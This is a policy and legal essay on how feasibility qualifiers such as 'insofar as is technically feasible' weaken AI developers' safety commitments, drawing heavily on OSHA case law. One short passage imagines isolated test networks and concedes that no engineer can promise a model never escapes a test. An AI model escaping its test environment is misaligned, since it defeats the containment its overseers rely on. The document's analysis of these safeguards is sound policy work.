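# How feasibility qualifiers determine the real strength of AI safety commitments

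## Feasibility qualifiers and the commitments that contain them

A feasibility qualifier is a phrase that limits a duty to what can be done, afforded or reasonably expected. Examples include "to the extent feasible", "where technically feasible" and "so far as is reasonably practicable". Workplace safety law has relied on such phrases for decades, and they now appear in laws and company policies on severe risks from advanced AI. They can matter as much as the safeguard that a commitment names.

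Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) classifies the company's most capable models as Moderate, High or Critical risk. A model is Critical if it would provide a way to cause a catastrophe that nobody would have without it, and Meta cannot reduce that risk by other means. For such a model, Meta promises to restrict access to a few experts and to add "security protections to prevent hacking or exfiltration" (copying the model's files out of the company), followed by the qualifier "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

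The qualifier reduces Meta's commitment from protections that prevent theft, whatever they cost, to protections that are currently possible and that its business can afford. Suppose a foreign intelligence service stole a Critical model. Without the qualifier, Meta would have to argue that it had the promised protections and that they failed. With it, Meta could also argue that nothing better existed or that better protections were too expensive.

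In the same table, Meta promises the same "security protections" for a High model without the feasibility qualifier, so the firmer wording covers the less dangerous model. Perhaps Meta hedged only where it doubted it could deliver, since a Critical model would attract the most capable thieves. In April 2026 Meta replaced the document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it described in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as "more rigorous". The new framework keeps the qualifier for the Critical tier and still has none for the High tier.

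### Kinds of qualifier, and wording that resembles one

Qualifiers differ in the excuses they allow. "Possible" and "technically feasible" allow technical limits as an excuse. "Commercially practicable" adds financial ones. "Reasonable" and "reasonably practicable" allow a safeguard's cost to be weighed against the risk it removes. "State of the art" ties a duty to the level of technique that a law treats as currently attainable, which rises as technique improves. Some AI companies also use a competitor condition, which makes a safeguard depend on what rival developers do.

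Other loose wording in the same documents leaves the standard unclear but does not excuse a company that cannot meet it. OpenAI's policy, as excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires "robust and effective safeguards" before the company deploys a model with dangerous capabilities. "Robust" does not specify how much protection is enough, but if OpenAI cannot build a robust safeguard, it may not deploy the model. A feasibility qualifier would reduce the requirement to whatever protection the company could manage, and the company could then deploy the model unless another clause prohibited it.

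A trigger condition determines when a duty begins. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, called promises with such conditions "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. The trigger "if the model reaches High" concerns the model, whereas the qualifier "if feasible" concerns the company's means. A developer can use test results to dispute whether the trigger has been met, and engineering evidence and financial accounts to dispute whether a protection is feasible.

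All twelve company policies that METR examined also allow for revision. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023 of the policy from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An amendment can weaken a commitment far more than a qualifier does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic's third major version removed its promise to pause development unilaterally. Anyone can find an amendment by comparing the old text with the new, but outsiders may never learn that a company has relied on a qualifier, because doing so changes no text.

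The weakest commitments leave the decision entirely to the company. Stelling and colleagues found "may consider" or "as appropriate" in most companies' promises to pause. They also found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, replaced "would" with "may" between two versions of its policy in 2025. A company that "may" take a measure can skip it even when it is cheap and easy, which a company that must take it "where feasible" cannot do.

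### Where the qualifiers appear

A frontier safety policy is a company's published document on how it will handle severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve had done so. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, eleven commit the company to securing the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), and eight give conditions for halting development.

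These documents began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write such a policy, publish it and comply with it. A phrase that a company chose for a voluntary document can therefore end up limiting a legal duty. Stelling and colleagues put the fine at up to $1 million for each violation, but warn that it remains legally unclear what a violation is. Other AI laws take different forms. The European Union's AI Act places obligations directly on the makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a Utah law that requires chatbots in various uses to identify themselves as synthetic. Colorado's legislators chose a general duty of care for those who build or use automated decision systems.

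These AI laws have little record in court, whereas American workplace law has half a century of it. The *OSH Act of 1970* requires every employer to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and to obey the safety standards that the Secretary of Labor issues. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, writes those standards and inspects workplaces. A standard for a toxic substance usually includes an exposure limit, the highest concentration that workers may breathe. For these substances, the Act requires the Secretary to choose the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health, even after a working life of regular exposure.

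### Making a rule and enforcing it

Feasibility can come up twice under such a law, first when OSHA makes the rule. The agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments, holds a hearing if someone with an objection asks for one, and then issues the standard, which employers or unions can challenge in court. At this stage the dispute is about whether a whole industry, such as foundries, could get its air this clean by the deadline.

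Years later, an inspector visits one foundry and finds too much dust. OSHA cites the employer, who can contest the citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which Congress created to judge such cases. The dispute is now about one plant at one time, and the employer may raise an infeasibility defence, arguing that it could not comply. Both sides can be right, because a limit that an industry can meet in general may be impossible to meet in one old building.

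Under a frontier safety policy, the same company writes the rule, applies it to itself, and judges whether compliance was feasible.

### Six questions that fix a qualifier's strength

The same word can be demanding or nearly empty. Which it is depends on the answers to six questions.

1. What counts as an obstacle? A developer that has promised an isolated test network might object that no known design stops every escape. It might object instead that a good design costs too much, or that a rival without one would release its model first. A qualifier can admit the objection from physics and exclude those from cost and competition. Under the OSH Act, courts have split the word in two, as *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains. Technological feasibility concerns whether the means of meeting a requirement exist or can be developed in time. Economic feasibility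 concerns whether an industry can bear the cost and stay viable and competitive.

2. Whose ability counts? It could be this firm's, a typical firm's or the whole industry's. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve company policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median company scored 18% and the best, Anthropic, 34%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would score 54%. The scores rate written promises and not conduct, but they give an idea of how far "feasible" can stretch with the choice of yardstick.

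3. As of what date? The test could look to the day of the promise, the day of the accident or some future deadline. A future deadline makes room for a technology-forcing rule, one that demands more than current practice achieves, so that somebody has to develop the means. A company that may point to the tools it had when it signed has much less to do.

4. Who decides? Under the OSH Act an agency decides first and courts can overrule it. In company policies the decision usually rests with executives. OpenAI's policy, which Stelling and colleagues quote, makes its leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". By July 2026 the largest developers had published fuller policies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but some still lacked clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits.

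5. Who bears the burden of proof, meaning the duty to prove a disputed point and to lose if the proof fails? OSHA must support its finding that a standard is feasible with "substantial evidence". Its data come from site visits and industry surveys, and the *Harvard Law Review* note argues that this makes it hard for the agency to demand more than common industry practice. Had Congress told employers to prove that a stricter limit was infeasible, the same four words, "to the extent feasible", might well have produced cleaner air.

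6. What must the firm still do if the full duty is infeasible? Some wording releases it altogether. Other wording demands as much as it can manage, or a substitute. OSHA's 2006 standard for hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer, set a limit of 5 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Employers who paint aircraft could not reach that with ventilation and similar controls. OSHA required them to get the air down to 25 micrograms and to give their workers respirators for the rest.

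The OSH Act also contains a stricter answer to the last question, for employers who need more time. An employer can apply for a temporary variance, an order that excuses it from a standard. It must show that it cannot comply by the deadline because it lacks the staff, materials or equipment, or because it cannot finish the building work in time. The Act does not list cost as a reason. The employer must also take every available step to protect its workers in the meantime, submit a dated plan for compliance and tell the workers that it has applied. The workers can ask for a hearing. The order lasts at most a year and can be renewed twice.

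### The case for having qualifiers

Some absolute duties are impossible to meet. Bommasani and colleagues concede that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. If a law required developers to prevent every theft of a model, a developer with excellent security and one with almost none could both be in breach after a sufficiently skilled attack. The penalty would give neither much reason to spend more on security. A feasibility qualifier allows a court to distinguish between the two developers.

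When a duty is possible but ruinous to fulfill, people find ways not to notice that it applies. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply superficially. Stelling and colleagues report a related worry that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If finding that a model is dangerous would halt the company's main product, the staff who run the tests will feel pressure not to reach that finding. Similarly, a regulator that would have to shut down an industry to enforce its rule will probably not enforce it.

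Without a feasibility qualifier, a duty may never become law. The *Harvard Law Review* note traces "to the extent feasible" to Senator Peter Dominick. Congress added the phrase after he objected that the original text of the OSH Act could let the government "close every business" in the country. Recent evidence on AI points the same way but is less direct. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of American state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. Those bills differed in many ways besides their qualifiers, so the study cannot show that any particular phrase won a vote.

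Qualifiers also let drafters ask for more. Congress probably would not have promised, without any limit, that no worker would suffer material harm from a lifetime of exposure to toxic substances. It did promise this "to the extent feasible", and when textile employers argued that OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits, the Supreme Court disagreed, reading "feasible" as "capable of being done". A fixed numerical requirement, by contrast, has to be lenient enough for everyone to accept at the time of the vote, and it does not become stricter when better equipment arrives.

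Many critics of feasibility standards say they force industries to spend more on safety than it is worth. The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner object that the feasibility test has no clear moral or economic basis, and warn that it can also produce too little regulation. These criticisms concern laws under which a public agency has to show its evidence and a court can check it. Most promises in frontier safety policies have had no such check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own policies remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. The arguments for qualifiers are good reasons to excuse a company that could not do better, but they don't justify letting the company be the only judge of whether it could.

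## Technological feasibility, or what is "capable of being done"

Congress put "to the extent feasible" into section 6(b)(5) of the OSH Act, the provision on toxic substances, without defining the phrase. The U.S. Supreme Court later reconstructed the drafting history. In 1970, a House committee proposed requiring the Secretary of Labor to set the standard that best assured no employee would suffer "any impairment of health", and did not limit this to what was possible. In the Senate committee, Jacob Javits added "and feasibly" because he thought the House text could require absolute safety even if no one could achieve it.

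Senator Dominick's warning about closing every business concerned the Senate text, which already included Javits's addition. He noticed that the surest way to remove a danger "feasibly" would often be to ban the occupation. He first tried to delete the whole sentence. When that failed, he and the bill's sponsors worked out a new one that applied only to toxic materials and harmful physical agents, replaced "any" impairment with "material" impairment, and made "feasibly" limit the whole duty.

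The change in grammar matters because stopping an activity is nearly always possible. If a law required employers to prevent harm whenever feasible, it could require them to shut down. Dominick's wording requires them to reduce the danger only as far as they can while the work continues. Similarly, an AI company can always keep a model from being stolen by deleting it. A promise to protect the model "to the extent feasible", read as the Senate understood the phrase in 1970, would not require deletion.

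### The Cotton Dust case

The phrase reached the Supreme Court in a dispute over dust in cotton mills. Workers who breathe cotton dust for years can develop byssinosis, or brown lung, which in its severe form is irreversible and disabling. OSHA had estimates that at least 35,000 working and retired mill employees, or one in twelve, had the disabling form. In 1978 the agency limited the dust to 200 micrograms per cubic metre in yarn manufacturing, 750 in weaving and the step before it, and 500 in the industry's other processes. Mills had four years to comply, mainly by installing ventilation. OSHA put the total cost at $656.5 million.

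Technical limits had already shaped these numbers. A textile union had asked for a limit of 100 micrograms, which OSHA rejected as beyond the "technological capabilities of the industry". In weaving, OSHA concluded that dust controls might not work even if the mills spent massive sums. The mills wanted a limit of 500 micrograms for yarn. By OSHA's figures, about 25% of yarn workers would then have at least the mildest grade of byssinosis. Even at 200 micrograms, the most protective limit OSHA considered feasible, about 13% would.

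In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), usually called Cotton Dust, the manufacturers argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that OSHA also had to show a reasonable relationship between the rule's costs and its benefits. They wanted OSHA to decide whether the reduction in risk was significant in light of its cost, though they did not ask it to put a dollar value on each life. OSHA and the unions replied that the Act required the most protective standard that was technologically and economically feasible. Five justices agreed with OSHA and three dissented.

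Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, started from dictionaries, which define "feasible" as "capable of being done". On that reading, the Secretary must choose the most protective standard that industry can achieve. Congress had therefore already weighed costs against benefits when it passed the Act, and had put workers' health above every other consideration unless protecting it was unachievable. If OSHA weighed costs against benefits again and reached a different result, it would be overruling Congress.

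Brennan found support in other statutes, where Congress explicitly told agencies to compare costs with benefits when it wanted them to. A 1978 law on offshore drilling, for example, required the best "economically feasible" technologies, except those whose extra benefits clearly did not justify their extra costs. If "feasible" already implied such a comparison, the exception would have been pointless.

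The mills also relied on the Act's general definition of a standard, which covers measures "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. Brennan accepted that these words alone might allow some balancing of costs and benefits. But if this balancing favoured a limit of 1,000 micrograms when the mills could reach 500, and the general definition controlled, OSHA would have to choose 1,000. The phrase "to the extent feasible" would then have no effect on the standard.

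The ruling is narrow because the majority left open whether OSHA may weigh costs and benefits when it sets other kinds of standards or decides which hazard to regulate first. The mills had argued that, without such weighing, a rule could use up money that would save more workers elsewhere. The U.S. Supreme Court answered only that this argument belonged to other parts of the Act.

### Rehnquist's objection

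Justice Potter Stewart dissented because OSHA had not relied on any estimate of what this rule would cost. It had rejected its only such estimate as far too high and used one for a weaker rule instead. Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger, objected to the phrase "to the extent feasible". Congress could have required OSHA to compare costs with benefits, forbidden it to, or left the choice to OSHA. Rehnquist believed that members of Congress could not agree on any of these and used the phrase to hide their disagreement. He called it a "legislative mirage". If "feasible" meant only "capable of being done", he argued, Congress was merely telling the Secretary to do his duty. He also asked why the word should cover technical and economic obstacles but not administrative or even political ones.

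Rehnquist was right that the dictionary does not settle which obstacles count. The division into technological and economic feasibility came from OSHA and the lower courts, and a company's lawyer could ask just as fairly why "feasible" should not account for what competitors do. Still, the definition "capable of being done" was enough for the Court to reject the mills' main argument, that a limit they could reach was not worth reaching. A court that read "feasible" in an AI company's policy the same way would reject the same argument, though Cotton Dust would not bind it, because that decision interprets one section of one Act.

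The majority's reading may also weaken with time. In *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), a case about water pollution, Justice Antonin Scalia described *Cotton Dust* as holding only that OSHA was not required to weigh costs against benefits. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* points out that Scalia left out the reason for the holding, which was that OSHA had to set the lowest feasible limit. If a future court adopts Scalia's description, OSHA could choose to weigh costs against benefits and set a weaker limit.

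### The agency must first show a significant risk

A standard can be feasible and still be unlawful. In the Benzene case of 1980, a year before Cotton Dust, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new limit for benzene, a chemical in motor fuel and solvents that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The new limit would have cut permitted exposure from 10 parts per million of air to 1. OSHA's general policy for substances that cause cancer was to presume that no exposure was safe and to set the lowest feasible limit. When it proposed the rule, it therefore asked the public whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible level, without asking whether 10 was dangerous.

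The evidence of leukaemia came mainly from workers who had breathed benzene at very high concentrations. At two Ohio factories, researchers found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers, where they would have expected 1.4. But air measurements at one of the factories in 1948 had shown well over 100 parts per million, and up to 1,000 in some areas. OSHA conceded that it could not link the deaths to any particular exposure.

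The law review note *The Benzene Case* quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying at oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." He still ruled against OSHA in a plurality opinion, which is the lead opinion on the winning side when no opinion has majority support. Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Before OSHA may issue a standard, it must find that the workplace poses a significant risk that a change in practices can reduce. The agency bears the burden of proving that current exposures more likely than not pose a significant risk.

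Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but if regularly breathing petrol vapour that contained 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion, and in it Stevens did not say where in the millionfold gap between the two figures a risk becomes significant.

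OSHA might have passed this test using its opponents' evidence. An industry witness had calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over the 45-year working life that OSHA uses in its risk estimates, that comes to at most 15 deaths in a stable workforce of that size, or one for every 2,000 workers, which is half of Stevens's one in a thousand. OSHA lost because it relied on its presumption that no level was safe and never found that a risk of that size was significant.

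### Could a risk of AI catastrophe pass?

A regulator that had to meet the Benzene test for AI could not count past catastrophes and would need other evidence, which Stevens's opinion allows. Under that opinion, OSHA does not have to wait for deaths, calculate an exact probability or reach scientific certainty. It may make cautious assumptions, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supports them.

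The one-in-a-thousand figure also needs converting, because it describes one worker's chance of dying, while a catastrophe would endanger many people through a single event. If a model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that killed a tenth of the population, each person's risk would be one in a thousand. If that chance were one in a hundred million, each person's risk would be one in a billion. The regulator would have to produce evidence of where the true risk lies between these two figures.

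General arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous would probably fail, since they resemble the presumption OSHA relied on for benzene. A regulator would do better with findings about particular models. It might show that a model gives effective help with a biological weapon in controlled tests, that ordinary users can get past its safeguards, and that specialists think an attack is likely to follow. Each finding could be challenged, and the last would be the hardest to establish because it requires moving from what a model can do to how often someone will use it to kill. For cotton dust, OSHA had a curve linking each level of exposure to a rate of disease, but no such curve exists for AI capabilities.

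Stevens derived this hurdle from the Act's definition of a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safety, not from the word "feasible", so an AI law without similar wording to that definition need not contain it. Capability thresholds in company policies are a comparable hurdle. Meta's strongest protections apply only after Meta has classified a model as Critical, and no outsider can make that classification for Meta.

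### The test from the lead decision

An agency that has shown a significant risk must still prove that industry can do something industry may never have done. The federal appeals court in Washington explained how an agency can prove this in *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a challenge to OSHA's limit for lead in workplace air. OSHA had proposed lowering the limit from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 100, and finally chose 50.

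As *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* describes the test, the agency must show "a reasonable possibility" that "the typical firm" can develop and install controls that meet the limit in "most of its operations". Controls are equipment, such as ventilation and enclosures, and changes in working methods. They do not include respirators, the masks that filter the air a worker breathes.

The benchmark is thus an ordinary company, not the cleanest in the industry or the one with the oldest building. The words "most of its operations" allow exceptions. OSHA admitted that maintenance workers in lead smelters would still need respirators, but this did not invalidate the limit. In such operations, firms still had to install all feasible controls and reduce lead as far as those controls allowed.

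"A reasonable possibility" is a modest standard of proof. OSHA can meet it by pointing to technology already in use, or to technology that someone has conceived and that firms could refine and distribute before the deadline. It does not have to identify the one device that will solve the problem. For the major lead industries, OSHA relied heavily on a few experts, above all Melvin First of the Harvard School of Public Health. He testified that firms could achieve the limit with a thorough combination of controls, including basic ones that much of the industry had never tried.

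The court also had to explain how a standard could ever be infeasible when most OSHA standards require only "feasible" controls. Judge J. Skelly Wright answered that OSHA must first show with evidence that the industry in general can meet the limit. That proof creates a presumption of feasibility, and an employer who claims otherwise then has to prove it. No agency has shown what AI developers in general can do, so a company that relies on a feasibility qualifier in its safety policy has no presumption to overcome.

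The test can block a rule, at least for a while. For industries where OSHA had too little evidence, the court suspended the duty to reach the lead limit through controls alone and gave the agency six months to reassess, as OSHA (1981) reported that January. In December, OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1981) revised the agency's reasons again and rewrote the disputed compliance clause. Six industries contested the new findings, and the D.C. Circuit (1991) ruled on their challenges more than a decade after the original decision.

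### Technology-forcing rules

The word "develop" in the lead test reflects two 1975 decisions that established that the OSH Act permits technology-forcing rules, which demand more than current practice achieves.

One of them began with a rule that OSHA had dropped. Mechanical power presses stamp metal between two dies, and operators who fed them by hand sometimes lost fingers. In 1971 OSHA adopted a private industry code that barred operators from placing their hands in the dies, even when the press was not moving. In 1974 it withdrew this "no hands in dies" rule and relied on guards and automatic stopping devices instead. Unions sued. Mechanical feeders were the main alternative to hand feeding, but there was evidence that they could not handle as many as 47% of press operations, because some pieces of metal were too large, too small or too flimsy.

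The unions replied that technical impossibility was no excuse, and that Congress had intended some businesses to close. Gibbons (1975), in *American Federation of Labor & Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Brennan*, rejected this. The judge observed that the surest way to eliminate industrial hazards would be to eliminate industry, but that Congress mainly wanted to improve working conditions. Yet his decision also became a standard authority for the view that the Act is technology-forcing. The two positions are compatible because OSHA may not demand the impossible, but may require more by a later date than is possible today.

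The makers of vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, tested the extent of that power. OSHA had limited their workers' exposure to 1 part per million, averaged over eight hours. According to *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA* (1975), a digest in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, the evidence included cancers in rats at 50 parts per million and the recent deaths of 13 workers from a rare liver cancer. Firestone, Union Carbide, B. F. Goodrich and others challenged the limit in court. The industry argued that nothing in the record showed that plants could meet it, and that workers would have to wear respirators full time.

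The court upheld the rule, holding that OSHA was not bound to the technology of the day and could require companies to develop better technology. The manufacturers later met the limit, but the judges had little proof that they would. ELR's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, a comment written soon after the decision, observed that the judges had dealt "almost cursorily" with whether industry could comply. With 13 workers dead, they were willing to accept a weak prediction. The later decision on lead required more evidence but kept the principle that OSHA may set a limit no plant has ever reached.

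The courts accepted the risk that such a rule could turn out to be a mistake because the Act has ways to correct it, including temporary variances and new rulemaking. In the lead decision, the court added that OSHA should show that the new controls would substantially reduce exposure even if they fell short of the limit, so that employers would not spend heavily on equipment that achieved nothing.

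### What OSHA demands in practice

OSHA has made little use of this power. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* examined four OSHA health standards issued between 1992 and 2016, and found that the agency looks for controls that are "commonly known, readily available" and already in some use in the affected industries. In all four, technological feasibility determined how strict the limit was. For butadiene, a gas used to make synthetic rubber, unions asked for a limit of 0.2 parts per million and OSHA set it at 1. The agency admitted that the remaining risk was "clearly significant", at between 1.3 and 8.1 extra cancer deaths per 1,000 workers, a range entirely above Stevens's one in a thousand.

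Whether a limit is feasible can depend on which means of compliance an agency counts, as OSHA's treatment of respirators shows. OSHA proposed a limit of 1 microgram for hexavalent chromium but settled on 5, because at 1 too many workplaces would have needed respirators. At the lower limit, 9.5% of exposed workers would have worn them, compared with 3.5% at the higher one. At 5 micrograms, OSHA expected 10 to 45 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers. There are good reasons to prefer ventilation, since respirators hinder breathing and vision and often fit badly. But OSHA requires respirators in many of its own standards, so they are plainly capable of being used. The note concludes that OSHA has presented a policy preference as a technical limit.

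Because OSHA depends on evidence of current practice, the lowest feasible limit is probably lower than the lowest one it can prove feasible. A union that thinks OSHA's limit is too weak faces the same shortage of evidence, and hardly anyone can prove that a stricter limit would have been feasible. OSHA therefore has to prove only that its own limit is feasible.

### Two AI safeguards under the test

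Suppose Congress used the wording of section 6(b)(5) to let an agency set standards for AI developers, and the agency had shown a significant risk. One standard might require developers to test a model's hacking abilities only on machines with no internet connection. Organisations that handle secrets have run disconnected networks for decades, and a typical frontier developer has engineers who could build one. Some tests might need live websites, but the standard only has to be achievable in most operations. For those tests, the agency could require the closest substitute, such as copies of websites stored inside the network.

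The standard would therefore pass the feasibility test. Developers could not defeat it by arguing that the added safety isn't worth the slower testing that isolation causes, because Cotton Dust rules out that comparison. They would have a stronger case against a standard requiring that no model ever escape from a test, since no engineer can promise that.

Securing model weights against the best-resourced states is a harder case. A major intelligence service can recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, and save undisclosed software flaws for a single operation. No developer has publicly shown that it could withstand such an attack.

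Under the lead decision, the agency could still set the standard if it showed that someone had conceived suitable controls and that developers could refine and install them in time. It might point to processors that decrypt the weights only inside the chip, to caps on how fast data can leave a data centre, and to procedures that prevent any one employee from reaching a full copy. Each of these exists in some form. Experts would have to judge whether together they would stop a determined state, as they had to judge Melvin First's combination of dust controls. A deadline of one year would probably be too short. With several years, and credible specialists willing to testify that the combination should work, a court might uphold the standard. Even if the standard fell short, it would meet the requirement to do some good, because security that fails against the strongest states can still stop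 criminals and weaker states.

Security is harder to measure than dust, however. Inspectors can check a foundry's compliance with an air sampler, but a developer could defeat every attack its own testers staged and still lose its weights to a method none of them had thought of. Proof that a given level of security is achievable would therefore always be weaker than proof about air, and it would go out of date because attackers, unlike lead dust, improve. The agency could defend its rule more easily if it required specific controls and updated the list.

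Meta's promise to protect a Critical model "insofar as is technically feasible" uses the same key word but works differently. It sets no deadline, and its present tense suggests that the test is what can be done at the time. Meta would have to install the best protection available, but it would not have to develop anything better. An agency with OSHA's powers could give the industry a deadline for developing a missing technology, but nobody can set one under Meta's clause, so the company can cite infeasibility for as long as the technology is missing.

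## Economic feasibility, or what an industry can afford

Meta's clause on Critical models also excuses the company from protections that exist but are not "commercially practicable". The OSH Act requires whatever is "feasible" and doesn't mention commercial practicability. If "feasible" means "capable of being done", cost seems not to matter, because a protection can be possible even if it would bankrupt the company. American courts nevertheless accepted cost as a limit seven years before Cotton Dust, in a case that unions had brought to get stronger protection.

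*Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (McGowan, 1974) concerned a federal limit on asbestos dust. The Secretary of Labor had decided to lower the permitted concentration from five fibres per millilitre of air to two, as the federal research institute on workplace health had recommended, but gave employers about four years to comply, until July 1976. The unions objected that the Secretary had granted the extra time for economic reasons, which they said the Act did not allow. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, rejected this argument. Judge McGowan reasoned that a "prohibitively expensive" standard is not feasible in the common usage of the word. In his reading, Congress had accepted that safety would raise production costs substantially, but had not meant to protect workers by making it generally impossible for their employers to stay in business.

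McGowan did not want to let "recalcitrant employers" avoid compliance. A standard can be feasible even if it reduces profits or closes a company that has lagged behind its industry on safety and now cannot afford to catch up. Cost becomes a stronger objection as the financial harm extends to more of the industry. If only a few leading firms could make the changes quickly, the Secretary might have to allow more time to keep them from taking over the market. The Secretary could also consider whether an industry would lose business to imports or substitute products.

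The unions did win one point on the deadline. The Secretary had set the same date for every industry, although the evidence suggested that some could comply almost immediately. His only explanation was "reasons of practical administration", and McGowan sent that part of the rule back for a better one. Industries that needed four years could have them, but their need did not justify giving the same time to industries that could comply sooner.

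### The economic half of the lead decision

Six years later, the D.C. Circuit turned McGowan's examples into a test in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), which reviewed OSHA's lead exposure standard. OSHA must reasonably estimate what compliance will cost, then show a reasonable likelihood that the cost will not threaten the "existence or competitive structure" of an industry, even if it means disaster for some marginal firms. A rule could therefore close the weakest few of several hundred foundries, but it could not leave one company with the whole market.

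A large total cost proves little by itself, so the judges compared it with the industry's profits and asked how much of it customers would end up paying. In November 1978, shortly before the final lead rule, OSHA's head, Eula Bingham, told a union conference that she did not understand a society unwilling to pay a dollar more for a battery to save the lives of the workers who made it. The judges criticised her for appearing biased, but they too accepted that a healthy industry can pass large costs on to its customers. Some industries can also absorb large costs themselves. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Upholds OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard, Deals Setback to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), the evidence in the cotton dust case suggested that the industry could absorb $2.7 billion, about four times what OSHA expected its rule to cost.

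To estimate the cost of the lead rule, OSHA started with figures from consultants and the industries themselves, then removed what it regarded as double counting. It subtracted the cost of complying with other regulations, productivity gains, and tax relief on new equipment. It also subtracted whatever firms still had to spend to meet the old limit of 200 micrograms, so a company that had ignored that limit could not use the cost of catching up as evidence that the new one was unaffordable. The D.C. Circuit allowed such corrections as long as OSHA identified each overestimate and explained its size.

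For the many industries with little lead in the air, OSHA estimated annual costs of $134 per exposed worker and said nobody had offered evidence that these industries couldn't pay. The seven primary smelters, which extract lead from ore and were run by four companies, were a harder case. OSHA gave them ten years to reach the final limit. More time lets firms spread out the expense, and the judges noted that giving competing firms the same deadline also prevents harm to competition.

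### The 2016 silica rule

Neither the Act nor the courts have set a percentage at which a cost becomes too high. OSHA generally considers a standard economically feasible if its annual compliance cost is less than 1% of an industry's revenue or 10% of its profit. OSHA describes these screening levels as "fairly modest". If the cost exceeds them, the agency has to look more closely, but it may still find the standard feasible.

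In its 2016 silica rule, for example, OSHA lowered the limit on silica dust to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, from 100 in most industries and 250 in construction. Silica is a compound found in sand, rock and concrete, and breathing its dust can cause silicosis, an irreversible lung disease. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 642 deaths a year.

One affected industry was hydraulic fracturing, in which companies pump water and sand underground to release oil and gas. OSHA estimated that compliance would cost 0.56% of revenue and 7.94% of profit. A company with $100 million in revenue and about $7 million in profit would thus pay $560,000 a year. Both percentages were below the screens, but compliance would have cost more than 10% of profit if actual costs were a little more than a quarter higher than OSHA estimated.

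The industry objected that these figures did not reflect a collapse in oil prices, which had already bankrupted some companies. OSHA replied that forecasts showed prices recovering and that the rule would cost little compared with the swings in energy prices the industry already faced. It also gave fracturing companies five years to comply. Costs for the smallest employers exceeded the screens, so OSHA examined those costs further and concluded that the rule still did not threaten massive dislocation in the industry.

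In *North America's Building Trades Unions v. OSHA* (2017), the D.C. Circuit rejected every industry challenge to the rule. It held that small firms' costs above the screening thresholds did not make the rule infeasible, because the test applies to the industry as a whole and a rule can pass it even if some marginal companies fail.

The D.C. Circuit also rejected a challenge based on a rival estimate for foundries. The foundries' consultants had calculated the cost of a full set of controls for each plant and reached much higher totals than OSHA, which had multiplied a cost per worker by the number of workers exposed. The court acknowledged that either method could mislead, but declined to choose between them because OSHA only had to support its own method with substantial evidence. The dispute made little difference, since even twice OSHA's estimate would barely have exceeded the screening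 thresholds.

If an agency applied the same screens to AI developers, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face nearly $100 million a year in new safety costs without reaching the revenue screen's threshold. The profit screen would be less useful for a developer that loses money, because there would be no profit to compare with the cost. The agency would have to ask instead whether investors would keep funding the company with the rule in force.

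### When the duty of proof defeats the rule

All this evidence takes time to assemble. OSHA adopted its first silica limits in 1971, concluded in the 1990s that workers needed a new rule, and issued one in 2016. In 1989 it had tried to go much faster by setting limits for 428 substances in a single rule, and it judged the cost by averaging the expense across each broad sector of employers.

In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down all 428 limits. The judges objected that a sector-wide average could hide an industry that the rule would ruin. They also found that OSHA had not shown, substance by substance, that existing exposures posed a significant risk. Unions had joined the litigation because they considered some of the limits too weak, but the ruling brought back the older limits, most of which dated from 1971.

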